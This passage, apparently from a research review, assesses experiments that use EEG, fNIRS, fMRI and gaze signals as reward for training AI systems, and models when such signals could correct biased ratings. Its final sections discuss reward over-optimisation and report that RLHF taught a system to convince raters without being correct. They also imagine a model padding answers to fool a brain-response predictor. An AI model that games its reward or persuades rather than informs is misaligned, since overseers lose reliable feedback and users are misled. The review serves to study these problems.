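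How the signals are analyzed also affects the scores a good deal. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), a shorter report on an earlier analysis, gave 77% for two classes and 72% for three, also with 25 participants. In one comparison, keeping only a few features of the signal raised the score from 72% to 86%.

The labels recorded how well the agent was playing, regardless of what the viewer thought of it. A participant who had stopped paying attention got the same label as one who reacted to every crash, and some participants described the watching sessions as "boring". When people controlled the agent, they reported more mental effort, so a decoder might have detected effort in those sessions. The design provides no way to distinguish attention or effort from value.

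### Changing the reward made no difference

In 2026 the team used these recordings to train a robot. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, took the data of 21 people who had watched or controlled the block-moving robot. They fed the recorded episodes to a new simulated robot during its training and used the decoder's verdicts to adjust one of three quantities:

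- the reward for each step
- the Q-value, which is the robot's own estimate of how much total reward will follow from an action
- the priority, which determines how often the robot relearns from an episode

The adjustment had the form

new number = (old number + c × typical number for the predicted class) × β

where c is the decoder's confidence and β is a scaling factor. Suppose the robot gives an action a Q-value of 2, and good actions typically have a Q-value of 5 and bad ones 1. With c = 0.7 and β = 1, the new Q-value is 5.5 if the decoder calls the action good and 2.7 if it calls it bad.

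Adjusting the Q-values made the robot learn clearly faster than a robot that got the same episodes without brain data. Adjusting the priorities helped a little, and adjusting the reward made almost no difference. The brain data did not help if the robot already succeeded more than about a fifth of the time before receiving it.

This is discouraging for reward modelling, because a reward model influences training only through the reward. Santaniello and colleagues suggest that Q-values work better because they affect the robot's choices most directly. The training method may also have contributed. It reuses failed attempts by treating wherever the block ended up as the goal, and the standard version recalculates the reward to match, which could erase much of the adjustment. RLHF for chatbots doesn't do this, so the result may not carry over.

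To test whether the brain data caused the improvement, Santaniello and colleagues randomly flipped some of the decoder's outputs. The more they flipped, the smaller the gain, and they conclude that the gain came from the neural signal. But flipping half of the two-class outputs makes them random. At that level, in the sessions where people had only watched, performance fell to about that of the three-class decoders, which still beat the baseline in most comparisons. So part of the gain probably came from the adjustment itself rather than the brain data.

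A more basic problem is that the labels "good" and "bad" came from comparing the robot's actions with those of a near-optimal policy, meaning a robot controller that already performed the task well. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed viewers would agree with this policy. A developer who had such a policy could give the robot these labels directly, without the decoder's errors. The experiment shows that some of the information in the labels can be recovered from viewers' brain signals recorded with a headband, but not that the viewers added any information.

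### A car that learned to avoid alarming scenes

An error potential arrives only after the error, which is too late to prevent a crash. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, therefore trained a model to predict people's brain responses from what was on the road. Of the experiments described here, this is the closest in form to the original proposal, because the researchers fitted a function to a neural signal and then used it to score new scenes without anyone wearing an EEG cap.

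The researchers recruited 32 people to drive in virtual reality but excluded 12 who got motion sick or weren't engaged enough in the task. The remaining 20 followed a car that braked without warning every few seconds. When it braked, their EEG showed a P3, a positive wave that peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising or demanding event. The wave was larger when participants had to brake themselves than when an AI system braked for them.

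Zhuang and colleagues labelled each braking event as producing a strong or a weak response, with a threshold that put half of the events in each group. A small neural network learned to predict the label from simplified images of the road and was right 82% of the time. They then trained a simulated car with this reward:

reward = − (predicted probability of a strong response) − 100 for a collision − 1 for standing still + a bonus for keeping a suitable distance

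For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on human choices. Three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second driving clips, which took about ten hours. The driving score combines distance covered with a penalty for collisions and has a maximum of 100.

| Training signal | Score when the car ahead brakes | Score when turning left across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No human signal | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
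| Reward model fitted to human comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted EEG response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

In the braking test, the predicted EEG response clearly helped, but its 13-point lead over the human comparisons is much less certain. Each figure comes from five training runs. If the ranges are standard deviations across those runs, the lead has a standard error of about 22 points. The 8-point lead in the left-turn test is just as uncertain.

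The predictor may simply have learned that strong responses occur when the car ahead is close and getting closer. If so, a hand-written penalty for short distances might have worked just as well, and the simulator already had the distances and speeds needed to calculate one. Zhuang and colleagues did not test such a penalty.

Unlike in the other experiments, the label was the size of the brain response itself, so the predictor's output didn't depend on anyone's ratings or on a script. But the P3 grows with surprise and effort, and it isn't a measure of value. In traffic, scenes that startle drivers are usually bad, so penalising the response makes sense. A reward model for text that did the same would penalise plot twists, good jokes and any explanation that took some concentration to follow.

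### Film reviews and a language model

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, applied the idea to text. They used an existing dataset of EEG and eye-movement recordings from 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. An earlier project had labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Harada and Oseki turned these labels into pairs in which the positive sentence always counted as the preferred one.

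Their decoder was Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, modified to output a score. For each word, it received the text and 840 numbers describing the reader's EEG while they looked at that word. Harada and Oseki measured how often the decoder gave the positive sentence the higher score.

| Input to the decoder | Llama 3 | Llama 3, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
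| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The EEG added 3.6 percentage points for the first model and 2.5 for the second. The noise test shows that the decoder didn't improve just because it had more inputs. But random numbers differ from EEG in many ways, so the test was easy to pass. A harder test would pair each sentence with EEG recorded during a different sentence. This would keep the general character of the recordings and remove only the link to what the person was reading.

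The label was the sentiment of the review, which can differ from the reader's preference. Someone can enjoy a witty attack on a bad film and be bored by polite praise, but the decoder learned to score the praise higher. Participants also had to judge the sentiment of each sentence, so the EEG may reflect that judgement and contain little information about whether they liked what they read.

Harada and Oseki then trained GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They used direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model, and the decoder picked the preferred sentence in each pair. The decoder couldn't have served as an ordinary reward model because it needs a new EEG recording for each text it scores.

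The researchers compared the model trained with EEG to one trained on explicit human ratings. Only 47 of the sentences had such ratings, which yielded 506 pairs, so they limited every method to those pairs. The EEG model did about as well as the one trained on human ratings, or slightly better. But a third model, trained on the text-only decoder's choices, performed similarly, so the extra accuracy from EEG made little visible difference to the finished system.

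The evaluation also shows why EEG wasn't necessary for this task. Harada and Oseki used a standard sentiment classifier, along with GPT-4o to judge which of two reviews was more positive. Either could have chosen the preferred sentence in every training pair.

With more training pairs, the model's responses became more positive but sometimes made less sense. One prompt was the start of a scathing review that asked whether anyone needed a 77-minute film to explain its point. The trained model replied "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the players of a great team. It had learned to write what the labels rewarded, even when the result was poor writing.

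### Satisfaction with generated images

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with the most relevant labels. The researchers hope to help people who can't easily speak or type, such as some people with motor neurone disease, though their ten participants were healthy. Each participant read 130 prompts, saw an AI-generated image for each, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The decoder learned to predict this answer from the two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press. It was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

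That figure covers only the easier cases. Participants judged every image twice in quick succession, and Zhang and colleagues discarded trials where the two answers differed, because an undecided person may not produce a clear brain response. This is reasonable for testing whether satisfaction is detectable at all, but real users will often be undecided, and the accuracy for them is unknown.

The recordings end at a fixed interval before the button press, so if people answered faster when they liked an image, the decoder could have picked up traces of how long ago the image appeared. Recordings also can't be aligned this way for someone who can't press a button.

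Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder in a loop to guide image generation. A person looked at an image, and if the decoder classified them as satisfied, the process stopped. Otherwise, another AI model compared the image with the prompt and rewrote the prompt to fix any problems, and the image generator made a new image, up to five times. The brain signal guided this process without changing any model's weights.

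Viewers' satisfaction rose between the first and final images for all seven generators in the study. With GPT-4o's image generator, they were satisfied with 65% of the first images and 92% of the final ones. With Stable Diffusion XL, a much weaker generator, satisfaction rose from 3% to 28%. These figures come from the explicit answers of five people, so they don't depend on the decoder's output.

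However, the only baseline was the first image. Zhang and colleagues report no version that continued at random, rewrote the prompt a fixed number of times, or used an automatic checker to determine when to stop. They argue that the steady improvement over successive attempts shows that EEG provided more than a random restart, but the model that rewrote the prompts might have produced much of that improvement without EEG. The decoder contributed only a yes or a no, while the rewriting model had access to both the image and the original request and was instructed to correct any mismatch.

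A rough calculation suggests that the decoder could still have been useful. Suppose that rewriting did nothing, that every new image from GPT-4o had the same 65% chance of satisfying the viewer, and that the decoder was right 80% of the time. The loop would then accept 80% of the satisfying images it saw and 20% of the others, so the share of accepted images that satisfied the viewer would be

(0.65 × 0.8) / (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2) = 0.88

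This is close to the 92% that Zhang and colleagues found, so choosing when to stop could account for most of the gain. The calculation probably overestimates the success rate, since a generator that miscounts objects once is likely to do so again. For Stable Diffusion XL, the same assumptions give a success rate of about 10% after five attempts, compared with the actual 28%, so rewriting probably helped there.

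An automatic checker that was right 80% of the time would have done as well as the EEG. Zhang and colleagues scored every image with a possible checker, a model that estimates whether an image matches its description, but they used the scores only to evaluate the results. For a healthy user, the simplest alternative is to press a button. Zhang and colleagues intend the EEG for people who can't, and for them it might be valuable even if it is worse than a button press.

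The decoder came closer to measuring value than the others did, because its labels were the participants' own ratings of what they saw. But many of the prompts tested whether the image followed instructions, such as one that asked for seven ice cubes and three coins. "Unsatisfied" may often have meant that the viewer noticed a wrong number, which is closer to detecting an error than to valuing a picture. The signal also didn't depend on one region, since accuracy was still 75.9% after the researchers removed the frontal electrodes. And because the labels were explicit ratings, the decoder's accuracy can't show that it detected anything beyond what the ratings captured.

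### No reward model yet from the brain's value regions

The table lists the experiments by what they recorded, where the labels came from and what the signal trained or steered.

| Experiment | Signal | Source of the labels | What the signal trained or steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iturrate, 2010 | EEG error response | Whether the robot's action was right or wrong | Robot |
| Xu, 2021 | EEG error response | Whether the agent's move was wrong | Game-playing agents |
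| Kim and colleagues, July 2025 | Replayed EEG error response | Errors by a different robot | Simulated robot arm |
| Kim and colleagues, November 2025 | Replayed EEG error response | Errors by a different robot | Simulated robot arm |
| Santaniello and colleagues, 2025 | fNIRS from the prefrontal cortex | How well the agent was playing | Only the decoder |
| Santaniello and colleagues, 2026 | fNIRS from the prefrontal cortex | Comparison with a near-optimal policy | Simulated robot |
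| Zhuang and colleagues | EEG response to surprise and effort | Size of the brain response | Predictor of that response, then a simulated car |
| Harada and Oseki | EEG during reading | Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 Large |
| Zhang and colleagues | EEG while viewing images | Participants' own satisfaction | Nothing; it decided when to stop regenerating |

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a reward model to value signals from the vmPFC or the ventral striatum. A limited search of preprints found only Donoso's proposal, which is theoretical. He lists valuation as one of four areas where brain data might improve AI models, alongside perception, the execution of long tasks and the integration of concepts. Because brain data is scarce, he suggests saving it for the training steps where it would add the most. Researchers have used fMRI to train AI systems for other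 purposes. In 2018, for example, Ruth Fong and colleagues used recordings from the visual areas of a person looking at pictures to make image classifiers better at recognising objects.

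## When would a neural signal improve a reward model?

A developer could use a neural signal in at least four ways, which differ in how much they rely on it. The one that relies on it most is to drop ratings and fit the reward model to the signal alone, as with the simulated car that learned to avoid alarming scenes. This only makes sense if the signal is a better guide than ratings for every kind of answer, including answers that readers find surprising or hard to follow.

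Donoso, of Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, proposes keeping the ordinary reward model and adding the signal as a further source of reward. Training would then maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

θ stands for the AI system's adjustable numbers, and E is the average over prompts x and the system's answers y. The ordinary reward model supplies the score r. Researchers compute B from activity in brain regions such as the vmPFC or ventral striatum, and α sets its weight. The last term is the usual KL penalty with weight β, where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the system gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model.

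Suppose a warm answer has r = 2.0 and B = 0.2, while a candid one has r = 1.5 and B = 1.0. Leaving the penalty aside, the candid answer scores higher than the warm one if α is above 0.625 and lower if α is below it, but the formula does not determine which α is right.

Donoso also suggests training the reward model to predict neural signals alongside ratings. The model would then have two outputs, and the developer could use only the predicted rating as the reward. Learning to predict brain responses might help the model represent the text better. There is some precedent for this, since Mineault and colleagues describe a study in which speech models did better on language tasks after fine-tuning on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. This design is fairly safe because a bad neural signal can make the predicted ratings worse but is never used as the reward itself.

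The most modest design keeps the ratings unchanged and uses neural signals to weight them. If a decoder classified one rater as confident and another as unsure, the confident rating might get three times the weight. Researchers have tried this for group decisions. In *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, ten people matched pictures shown very briefly, and the researchers weighted each person's decision using response time and EEG features designed to reflect confidence. In a later study, *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, groups assisted in this way were more accurate than traditional groups. But these were perceptual tasks with a right answer, where confident people tend to be right. The benefit may not carry over to rating poems, since someone can be very confident that a poem is good without being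 a better judge of poems.

Almost any version needs a model that predicts brain responses to text nobody has read in a scanner. B, for example, needs a value for each of the many new answers the AI system writes during training. Weighting is an exception if the developer records every rater, but weighting ratings collected without recordings would still require predictions. Such a predictor is another reward model, fitted to different labels. Its only information about people's reactions comes from the original recordings, so the main question is whether those recordings are better labels than ratings, or at least usefully different ones.

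### If the only problem is noise

A simple model helps here. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Let V be the value the developer wants the reward model to learn, meaning how much a reader would value an answer after reflection and with good information. Suppose the rating R and the neural signal N are already on the same scale:

R = V + b_R + noise

N = V + b_N + noise

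Noise averages out over many readers or many similar answers. The biases, b_R and b_N, don't.

Start with no bias, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 in the rating and 3 in the signal. The developer combines them as

score = (1 − w) × R + w × N

If the two errors are independent, the variance of the score's error is (1 − w)² + 9w². This is smallest at w = 0.1, where it is 0.9 instead of 1. Averaging 1.11 ratings would give the same variance, so one recording is worth about 0.11 of an extra rating, and it takes nine recordings to replace one extra rating.

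Even that may be too optimistic, because the errors are probably not independent. If a reader skips a sentence, both her click and her brain response reflect an answer she only partly read. In the extreme case, the recording N equals R plus extra noise, and the best w is 0 however many people the developer scans. The shopping experiment came close to this case, as brain activity added almost nothing to people's own answers.

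So if noise is the only problem with ratings, neural signals are a poor remedy unless they become very cheap to collect or much less noisy than they are now.

### If ratings are biased

A neural signal has a real chance of improving a reward model if it reduces bias towards a particular kind of answer, such as flattery. A bias that raises every score equally doesn't matter, because it cancels out when the developer compares two answers.

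Suppose a flattering answer is worth 5 and a candid one 5.5, but raters overrate flattery by 1. The average ratings are then 6 and 5.5, and adding raters only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. If the neural signal also overrates flattery by 1, no choice of w helps. If it overrates flattery by 2, any positive w increases the error. The signal helps if it overrates flattery by less than 1 or underrates it.

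Suppose the signal has no bias. The weight that was best for reducing noise, w = 0.1, lowers the flattering answer's score only to 5.9, which is still too high. Ranking the answers correctly requires a w above 0.5. With 100 readers, noise hardly matters, and the w that minimizes the average squared error for flattering answers is about 0.92, so the signal should get most of the weight even though it was nearly useless for reducing noise.

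A neural signal is therefore worth adding only if its biases differ from those of ratings. The table gives a rough guess at which biases differ, based on the experiments described earlier.

| Source of error | Affects ratings? | Affects the neural signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the wrong button | Yes | No |
| Wanting to seem polite or thoughtful | Yes | Probably less |
| Enjoying flattery | Yes | Probably |
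| Believing a false claim | Yes | Yes |
| Being startled, or reminded of childhood | A little | Yes |

The second row looks most promising. Mineault and colleagues also suggest using brain data for things people do well but can't explain, such as reading a social situation. But someone who senses that a draft apology is insincere can choose the other draft without knowing why, so a brain recording would help only if her unease didn't affect her choice.

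A developer who has only ratings and recordings can't tell which is biased. If R exceeds N by 1 on flattering answers, raters may be overrating flattery by 1. The same gap would appear if the readers needed some encouragement, so that the raters were right and the brain signal was too low by 1.

### Agreement with ratings can't settle the matter

Most experiments on preferences have tested decoders by how often their predictions match people's ratings. This is a reasonable test of whether a recording contains any information about preference, but it can't show that the recording is better than the ratings, because any disagreement with the ratings counts as the decoder's error.

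Suppose raters judge 100 answers as good or bad and get 20 wrong, compared with what they would think on reflection. A decoder that detected considered value perfectly would match only 80% of the ratings, so it would look worse than one that had learned to copy the raters' mistakes and matched every rating. Training on the ratings has the same problem, because the decoder learns to predict V + b_R, which includes the raters' bias as well as the value.

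Noise is easier to deal with, because a decoder trained on many noisy ratings can learn the pattern behind them and be more accurate than any single rating. A researcher could check this by asking people to rate the same answers again a week later. If the first neural recording and the first rating together predicted the second rating better than the first rating did alone, the recording would contain information that was not in the first rating.

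Zhang and colleagues could have run a quick version of this test in their EEG study of generated images, but they discarded the trials where a person's two verdicts differed. Those were the trials in which a brain signal might have corrected a careless click. If they are right that undecided people produce no clear brain response, the signal is weakest where ratings most need correcting.

### Independent yardsticks

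To show that a neural signal corrects a bias, researchers need a measure of value that comes from neither the quick rating nor the scan. Several such measures exist, but each has gaps.

| Yardstick | What researchers would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later regret | Whether people who followed an answer are glad of it months later | Good advice can turn out badly through bad luck |
| Incentivised choice | Which answer people pay for, or commit to following | People also pay for things they regret |
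| Expert-checked correctness | Errors that specialists find with sources and time | Says little about tone or taste |
| Judgement after deliberation | Which answer people prefer after a week, having seen the facts and the opposing case | A persuasive answer can still mislead them |

Expert checking and judgement after deliberation are too slow to use on every answer, but a test needs only a sample of answers. Judgement after deliberation seems the best general choice because it is closest to what V stands for in the model. Expert checking is better when an answer makes factual claims.

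But a developer who has a sample of considered judgements can also use it to correct ratings without a scanner. If the sample shows that raters overrate flattery by 1, the developer can train a classifier to spot flattery and subtract 1. The developer could also fit the reward model directly to the considered judgements, even if there are only a few thousand of them. So the neural signal has to beat ratings already corrected with the same judgements. It could still do so if the biases were too varied to describe, or depended on the reader's state of mind and not on anything visible in the text.

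### What the reader doesn't know

No combination of ratings and recordings can correct an error that both contain in full. Suppose a false but convincing claim makes an answer seem better by an amount d. The rating and the signal both rise by d, and the combined score rises by

(1 − w) × d + w × d = d

If a reader believes an invented citation, any mixture of the two measures will be misleading, because the weight cancels out. Weighting ratings by confidence could even increase the error, since a deceived reader is likely to be confident.

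In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether an AI system's answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct. Standard RLHF made the system better at convincing them without making it better at the tasks. A neural target would not remove the incentive to convince people, because the system would still be rewarded when they believed it.

Some readers may half-notice a mistake and click anyway, and their brain activity might then contain a trace of doubt. But a box to tick when something seems off might also capture that doubt, so a developer should test both and compare them.

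For errors of this kind, money is better spent on giving readers more information, and AI assistance can help with that. Also in 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise code, and it caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist. An AI critic reduces d, which a scanner can't do, but it may share the blind spots of the system it checks, so it isn't a complete answer either.

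### Cheaper sources of the same information

Response time might show how strongly someone prefers an answer, and it takes almost no effort to record, so a developer may not need a brain signal. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a standard model of decisions in which evidence drifts towards one option or the other, with random jitter, until it reaches a barrier. The speed of the drift is the difference in reward between the two answers. If researchers ignore the response times, the model reduces to the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

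Response times matter most when preferences are strong. With barriers one unit from the starting point, a reward difference of 2 leads people to pick the better answer in 98.2% of choices, taking 0.48 units of time on average. Doubling the difference to 4 raises that share only to 99.97% but nearly halves the average time, to 0.25. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds that response times add information about preference strength when preferences are strong.

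The idea has done badly so far on real ratings of text. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which four people had judged each pair of answers. Their method ranks comparisons by strength of preference and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger. They tried several indicators of preference strength and tested the resulting models on a separate benchmark.

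| Clue to strength of preference | Result on the benchmark, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 percentage points better |
| Raters' own statement (slight or clear) | 0.6 points better, which could be chance |
| Response time | Performed poorly |

When it used rater agreement, the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that response time failed because raters also had to sort and justify their choices, which took up much of the time. Response time might work better with a simpler task.

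They also sorted the comparisons at random as a control, which any neural study should copy. The random order beat the main version of ordinary training on the dataset's own test questions, but not on the separate benchmark. Evidently, an extra training signal can appear to help even when it contains no information.

Adding raters has a proven benefit, and their agreement gives some indication of how strong a preference is as well as which answer is preferred. But more raters mostly reduce noise. Giving each rater more time and better sources should also reduce biases caused by haste and ignorance, so for advice or factual answers, ten careful judgements may well be more useful than a hundred quick ones. None of the experiments described here has directly compared the two.

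Raters can also show what they based their judgement on. Mineault and colleagues describe a project in which people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. Researchers then trained vision models to attend to the same parts, and the models relied less on brittle details. A rater could just as easily highlight the sentence that decided her choice.

### What gaze has added so far

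Eye tracking is the closest thing to a test of neural reward modelling. It records an involuntary response to each word and needs much less equipment than a brain scan, and researchers have already used it in reward models for text. The results look good at first, but they are less convincing given where the information came from.

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, gave reward models an estimate of how long a reader would look at each word. On one set of human preferences, accuracy rose from about 66% to 70–72% for the best version of each model. On another, it rose from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to 59–62%.

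But a separate model, trained on older reading experiments, predicted the gaze data from the text of these answers. Nobody's gaze was recorded as they read the answers, so the predictions contain nothing about how any reader reacted to a given answer. A good enough text model could produce the same predictions from the text. They might still help by passing on general knowledge about which words readers dwell on, or the extra inputs might simply make training easier. The main comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because it was with a model that had no extra inputs.

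A follow-up makes the second possibility more likely. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, because people take in some of the text on either side of the word they are looking at. On the first of those datasets, accuracy rose to 74.8%, from 69.2% with the earlier gaze method. Readers of English take in more text to the right than to the left, but a symmetrical spread worked almost as well (74.2%), so copying human vision closely wasn't important. The largest gain, from 65.7% to 74.2%, came on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model had judged the answers. Since the method helped to predict an AI model's judgments, the improvement there probably didn't come from hidden information about what people value.

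Gaze may be more useful for speeding up training. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used predicted gaze in the full procedure. One of their methods splits an answer's reward R among its words according to predicted reading time t:

reward for word i = R × e^(t_i) / (sum of e^(t_j) over all words)

If three words have reading times of 0, 0 and 1, they receive 21%, 21% and 58% of the reward. This gives the system more specific feedback than a single score for the whole answer. Training settled after 22 steps instead of 41 with one language model, and after 31 instead of 53 with another. The final systems scored about the same on a separate reward model. A neural predictor might also save computing time, which would be useful, but it would not change the AI's values.

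Recorded gaze, by contrast, can contain information about a particular reader. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they chose between two AI-generated images. Where people looked, excluding the last place, predicted their choice 68% of the time, but that is of little use to a developer who already has the choice. More interestingly, the number of times people looked back and forth between the images predicted with 66% accuracy whether they felt highly confident. Response time was 58% accurate, and always guessing the more common answer would have been 55% accurate.

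This is decent evidence for using gaze to weight ratings. It also has a smaller version of the circularity problem, because participants reported their confidence by pressing a key after each choice. To show that gaze improves on that key press, researchers would have to test which better predicts whether people later stand by their choice.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A convincing test would have people read pairs of answers to their own questions, such as how to plan an exercise routine or deal with a difficult colleague. Researchers would record brain activity with fMRI, which can cover both main value regions, along with gaze, response time and an immediate choice. Some pairs should include a flattering answer and a candid one, or a fluent but wrong answer and a plainly written correct one, because ratings err in a known direction in these cases.

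A week later, the same people would choose again after reading the relevant facts and the best case for each answer. This considered choice would be the main standard. Experts would check the factual claims separately, and after six months researchers would ask people whether they were glad of the advice they took.

The researchers would then train several reward models on the same answers.

| Training data | What the comparison would show |
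|---|---|
| Immediate choices only | The baseline |
| Choices and brain signals | Whether the proposal works |
| Choices and brain signals shuffled between answers | Whether any extra input would have helped |
| Choices, gaze, response time and stated strength | Whether cheaper signals do as well |
| More choices, or slower and better-informed ones, for the same money | Whether the scanner was worth its cost |

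Every model would have to predict considered choices by new people about new questions, from the text alone, because that is what a reward model does in use. If the researchers use some of the considered choices to tune the neural model, they must train the other models on those choices too. They should also publish their choice of brain regions and method of analysis in advance, because the method can greatly change the result of a scan.

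The test set would have to be fairly large. Suppose the baseline correctly predicts 65% of considered choices and the neural model 68%, and that their predictions differ on 15% of the pairs. An 80% chance of detecting that difference in accuracy would require about 1,300 test pairs, and more if each person contributes many of them. A test of this size is affordable because only the training pairs need a scan.

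The neural model would have to beat both the shuffled version and the best alternative use of the same money. If it beat the shuffled version but lost to slower ratings, the signal would be real but not worth buying. If it did better only on pairs where politeness had distorted the immediate choice, a developer could scan people for the topics of those pairs and use ratings for the rest. If it did no better than ratings on the flattering answers, more scanning of the same kind would be unlikely to help, because the scans and ratings would share the bias that most needs correcting.

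## What would go wrong if a model were optimised against a neural signal?

A reward model fitted to brain signals could predict people's considered choices on a fixed set of answers and still fail when used to train an AI system. Training keeps changing the system until it produces the highest-scoring answers, which may be unlike anything people read in the scanner. Apparently no reward model has yet been fitted to the brain's value regions, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary reward models and from images designed to produce brain responses.

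### How over-optimisation develops

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, because measuring over-optimisation directly would take an enormous number of human ratings. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

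In the simplest kind of optimisation, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold score then followed

improvement in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, a is how fast quality rises at first, and b is how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. Picking the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and an improvement of 1, which is the maximum. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and an improvement of only 0.75, so the extra searching has made the answers worse. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

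Newer training methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, although they train no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation as a built-in instability of training on a proxy.

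For neural signals, which are scarce, the most useful recent result concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model of training the improvement can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. The share of possible answers relevant to any one prompt is p, and a larger p means lessons from one prompt carry over better to others. With p = 0.01, 1,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 2.5σ, and 100,000 allow at most 3.9σ. The ceiling stops rising once K passes log(1 + 2pM), which is about 3.0 in the first case and 7.6 in the second. Optimisation beyond that point is either wasted or harmful.

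Aouad and colleagues tested the idea with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The best achievable improvement grew with √(log M), as predicted, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. This is partly good news for a developer with few brain recordings, because in the example a hundred times more data raises the best achievable improvement by only about 60%, but a small dataset also supports only a little optimisation.

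Reward models may also need a minimum amount of training data. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and training on the same data four times didn't help. Some brain datasets are smaller than that. In the EEG experiment on satisfaction with generated images, ten people judged 130 images each, which gives 1,300 judgements. Reward models built on newer language models may need fewer examples, because those models have already learned more in pretraining.

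In both studies, the gold model defined what counted as a good answer. Gao and colleagues note that this leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. That gap could be large with a neural signal, so over-optimisation could arise in the predictor, in the gap between the brain's response and the answer's value, or in the reader, who may change over months of use.

### Answers that fool the predictor

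Training rewards the AI system for a high predicted brain response, not a measured one. The system may therefore learn to produce text that scores highly but that no brain would respond to strongly.

Some of this happens even on familiar text, because the answers with the highest scores tend to be those that the predictor overrates. If its errors are independent of the true response and both follow a bell curve, then

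true rise = rise in score × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true response across answers and E is the variance of the predictor's error. With V = 1 and E = 3, only a quarter of the rise is real. This makes progress slower than it looks, but it doesn't make the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the actual decline mainly to unfamiliar text, where the link between score and quality breaks down. Suppose answers with a short personal story produced stronger responses in the scanner than answers without one. A system trained on that pattern might put a story into every answer, then add more, until even an answer about tax was mostly anecdotes. The predicted response could keep rising long after real readers had lost interest.

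### Images designed to produce a brain response

Experiments with images show that a predictor can still work under some optimisation. In the most relevant experiment, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (*NeuroVolve*, 2025) tried to control activity in the amygdala. They used models that predict brain responses to pictures, built from scans of eight people who had each seen thousands of photographs. They took 65 photographs with a predicted amygdala response near zero, adjusted a numerical description of each one to raise the prediction, and had an image generator draw the result. They made a second set by lowering the prediction. Six new people then saw both sets in a scanner, along with natural photographs that had high, low or near-zero predictions.

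Average amygdala responses differed clearly between the five sets of 65 images (F(4, 320) = 38.67), so the set explained about a third of the variation between images. Images designed to raise the response produced a higher one than the neutral photographs they came from, but the response to images designed to lower it wasn't significantly below the response to those photographs (p = 0.088).

The designed images did no better than the best natural photographs (p = 0.87), so optimisation found nothing stronger than a large photo collection already contained. But Chen and colleagues deliberately stopped early, at the first version of each image that came within 5% of the largest predicted change. They warn that the method may exploit prediction errors on unfamiliar images, and their experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if the search continued much further.

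Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, started from random noise and adjusted each image 2,500 times to raise the predicted response of one of five visual regions. They then scanned two people. In each person, four of the five regions responded most to the images designed for that region, and the difference was significant in three regions for one person and one region for the other. A second set of images, based on average predictions for four people, also worked in four new people, and the effect was significant in three regions.

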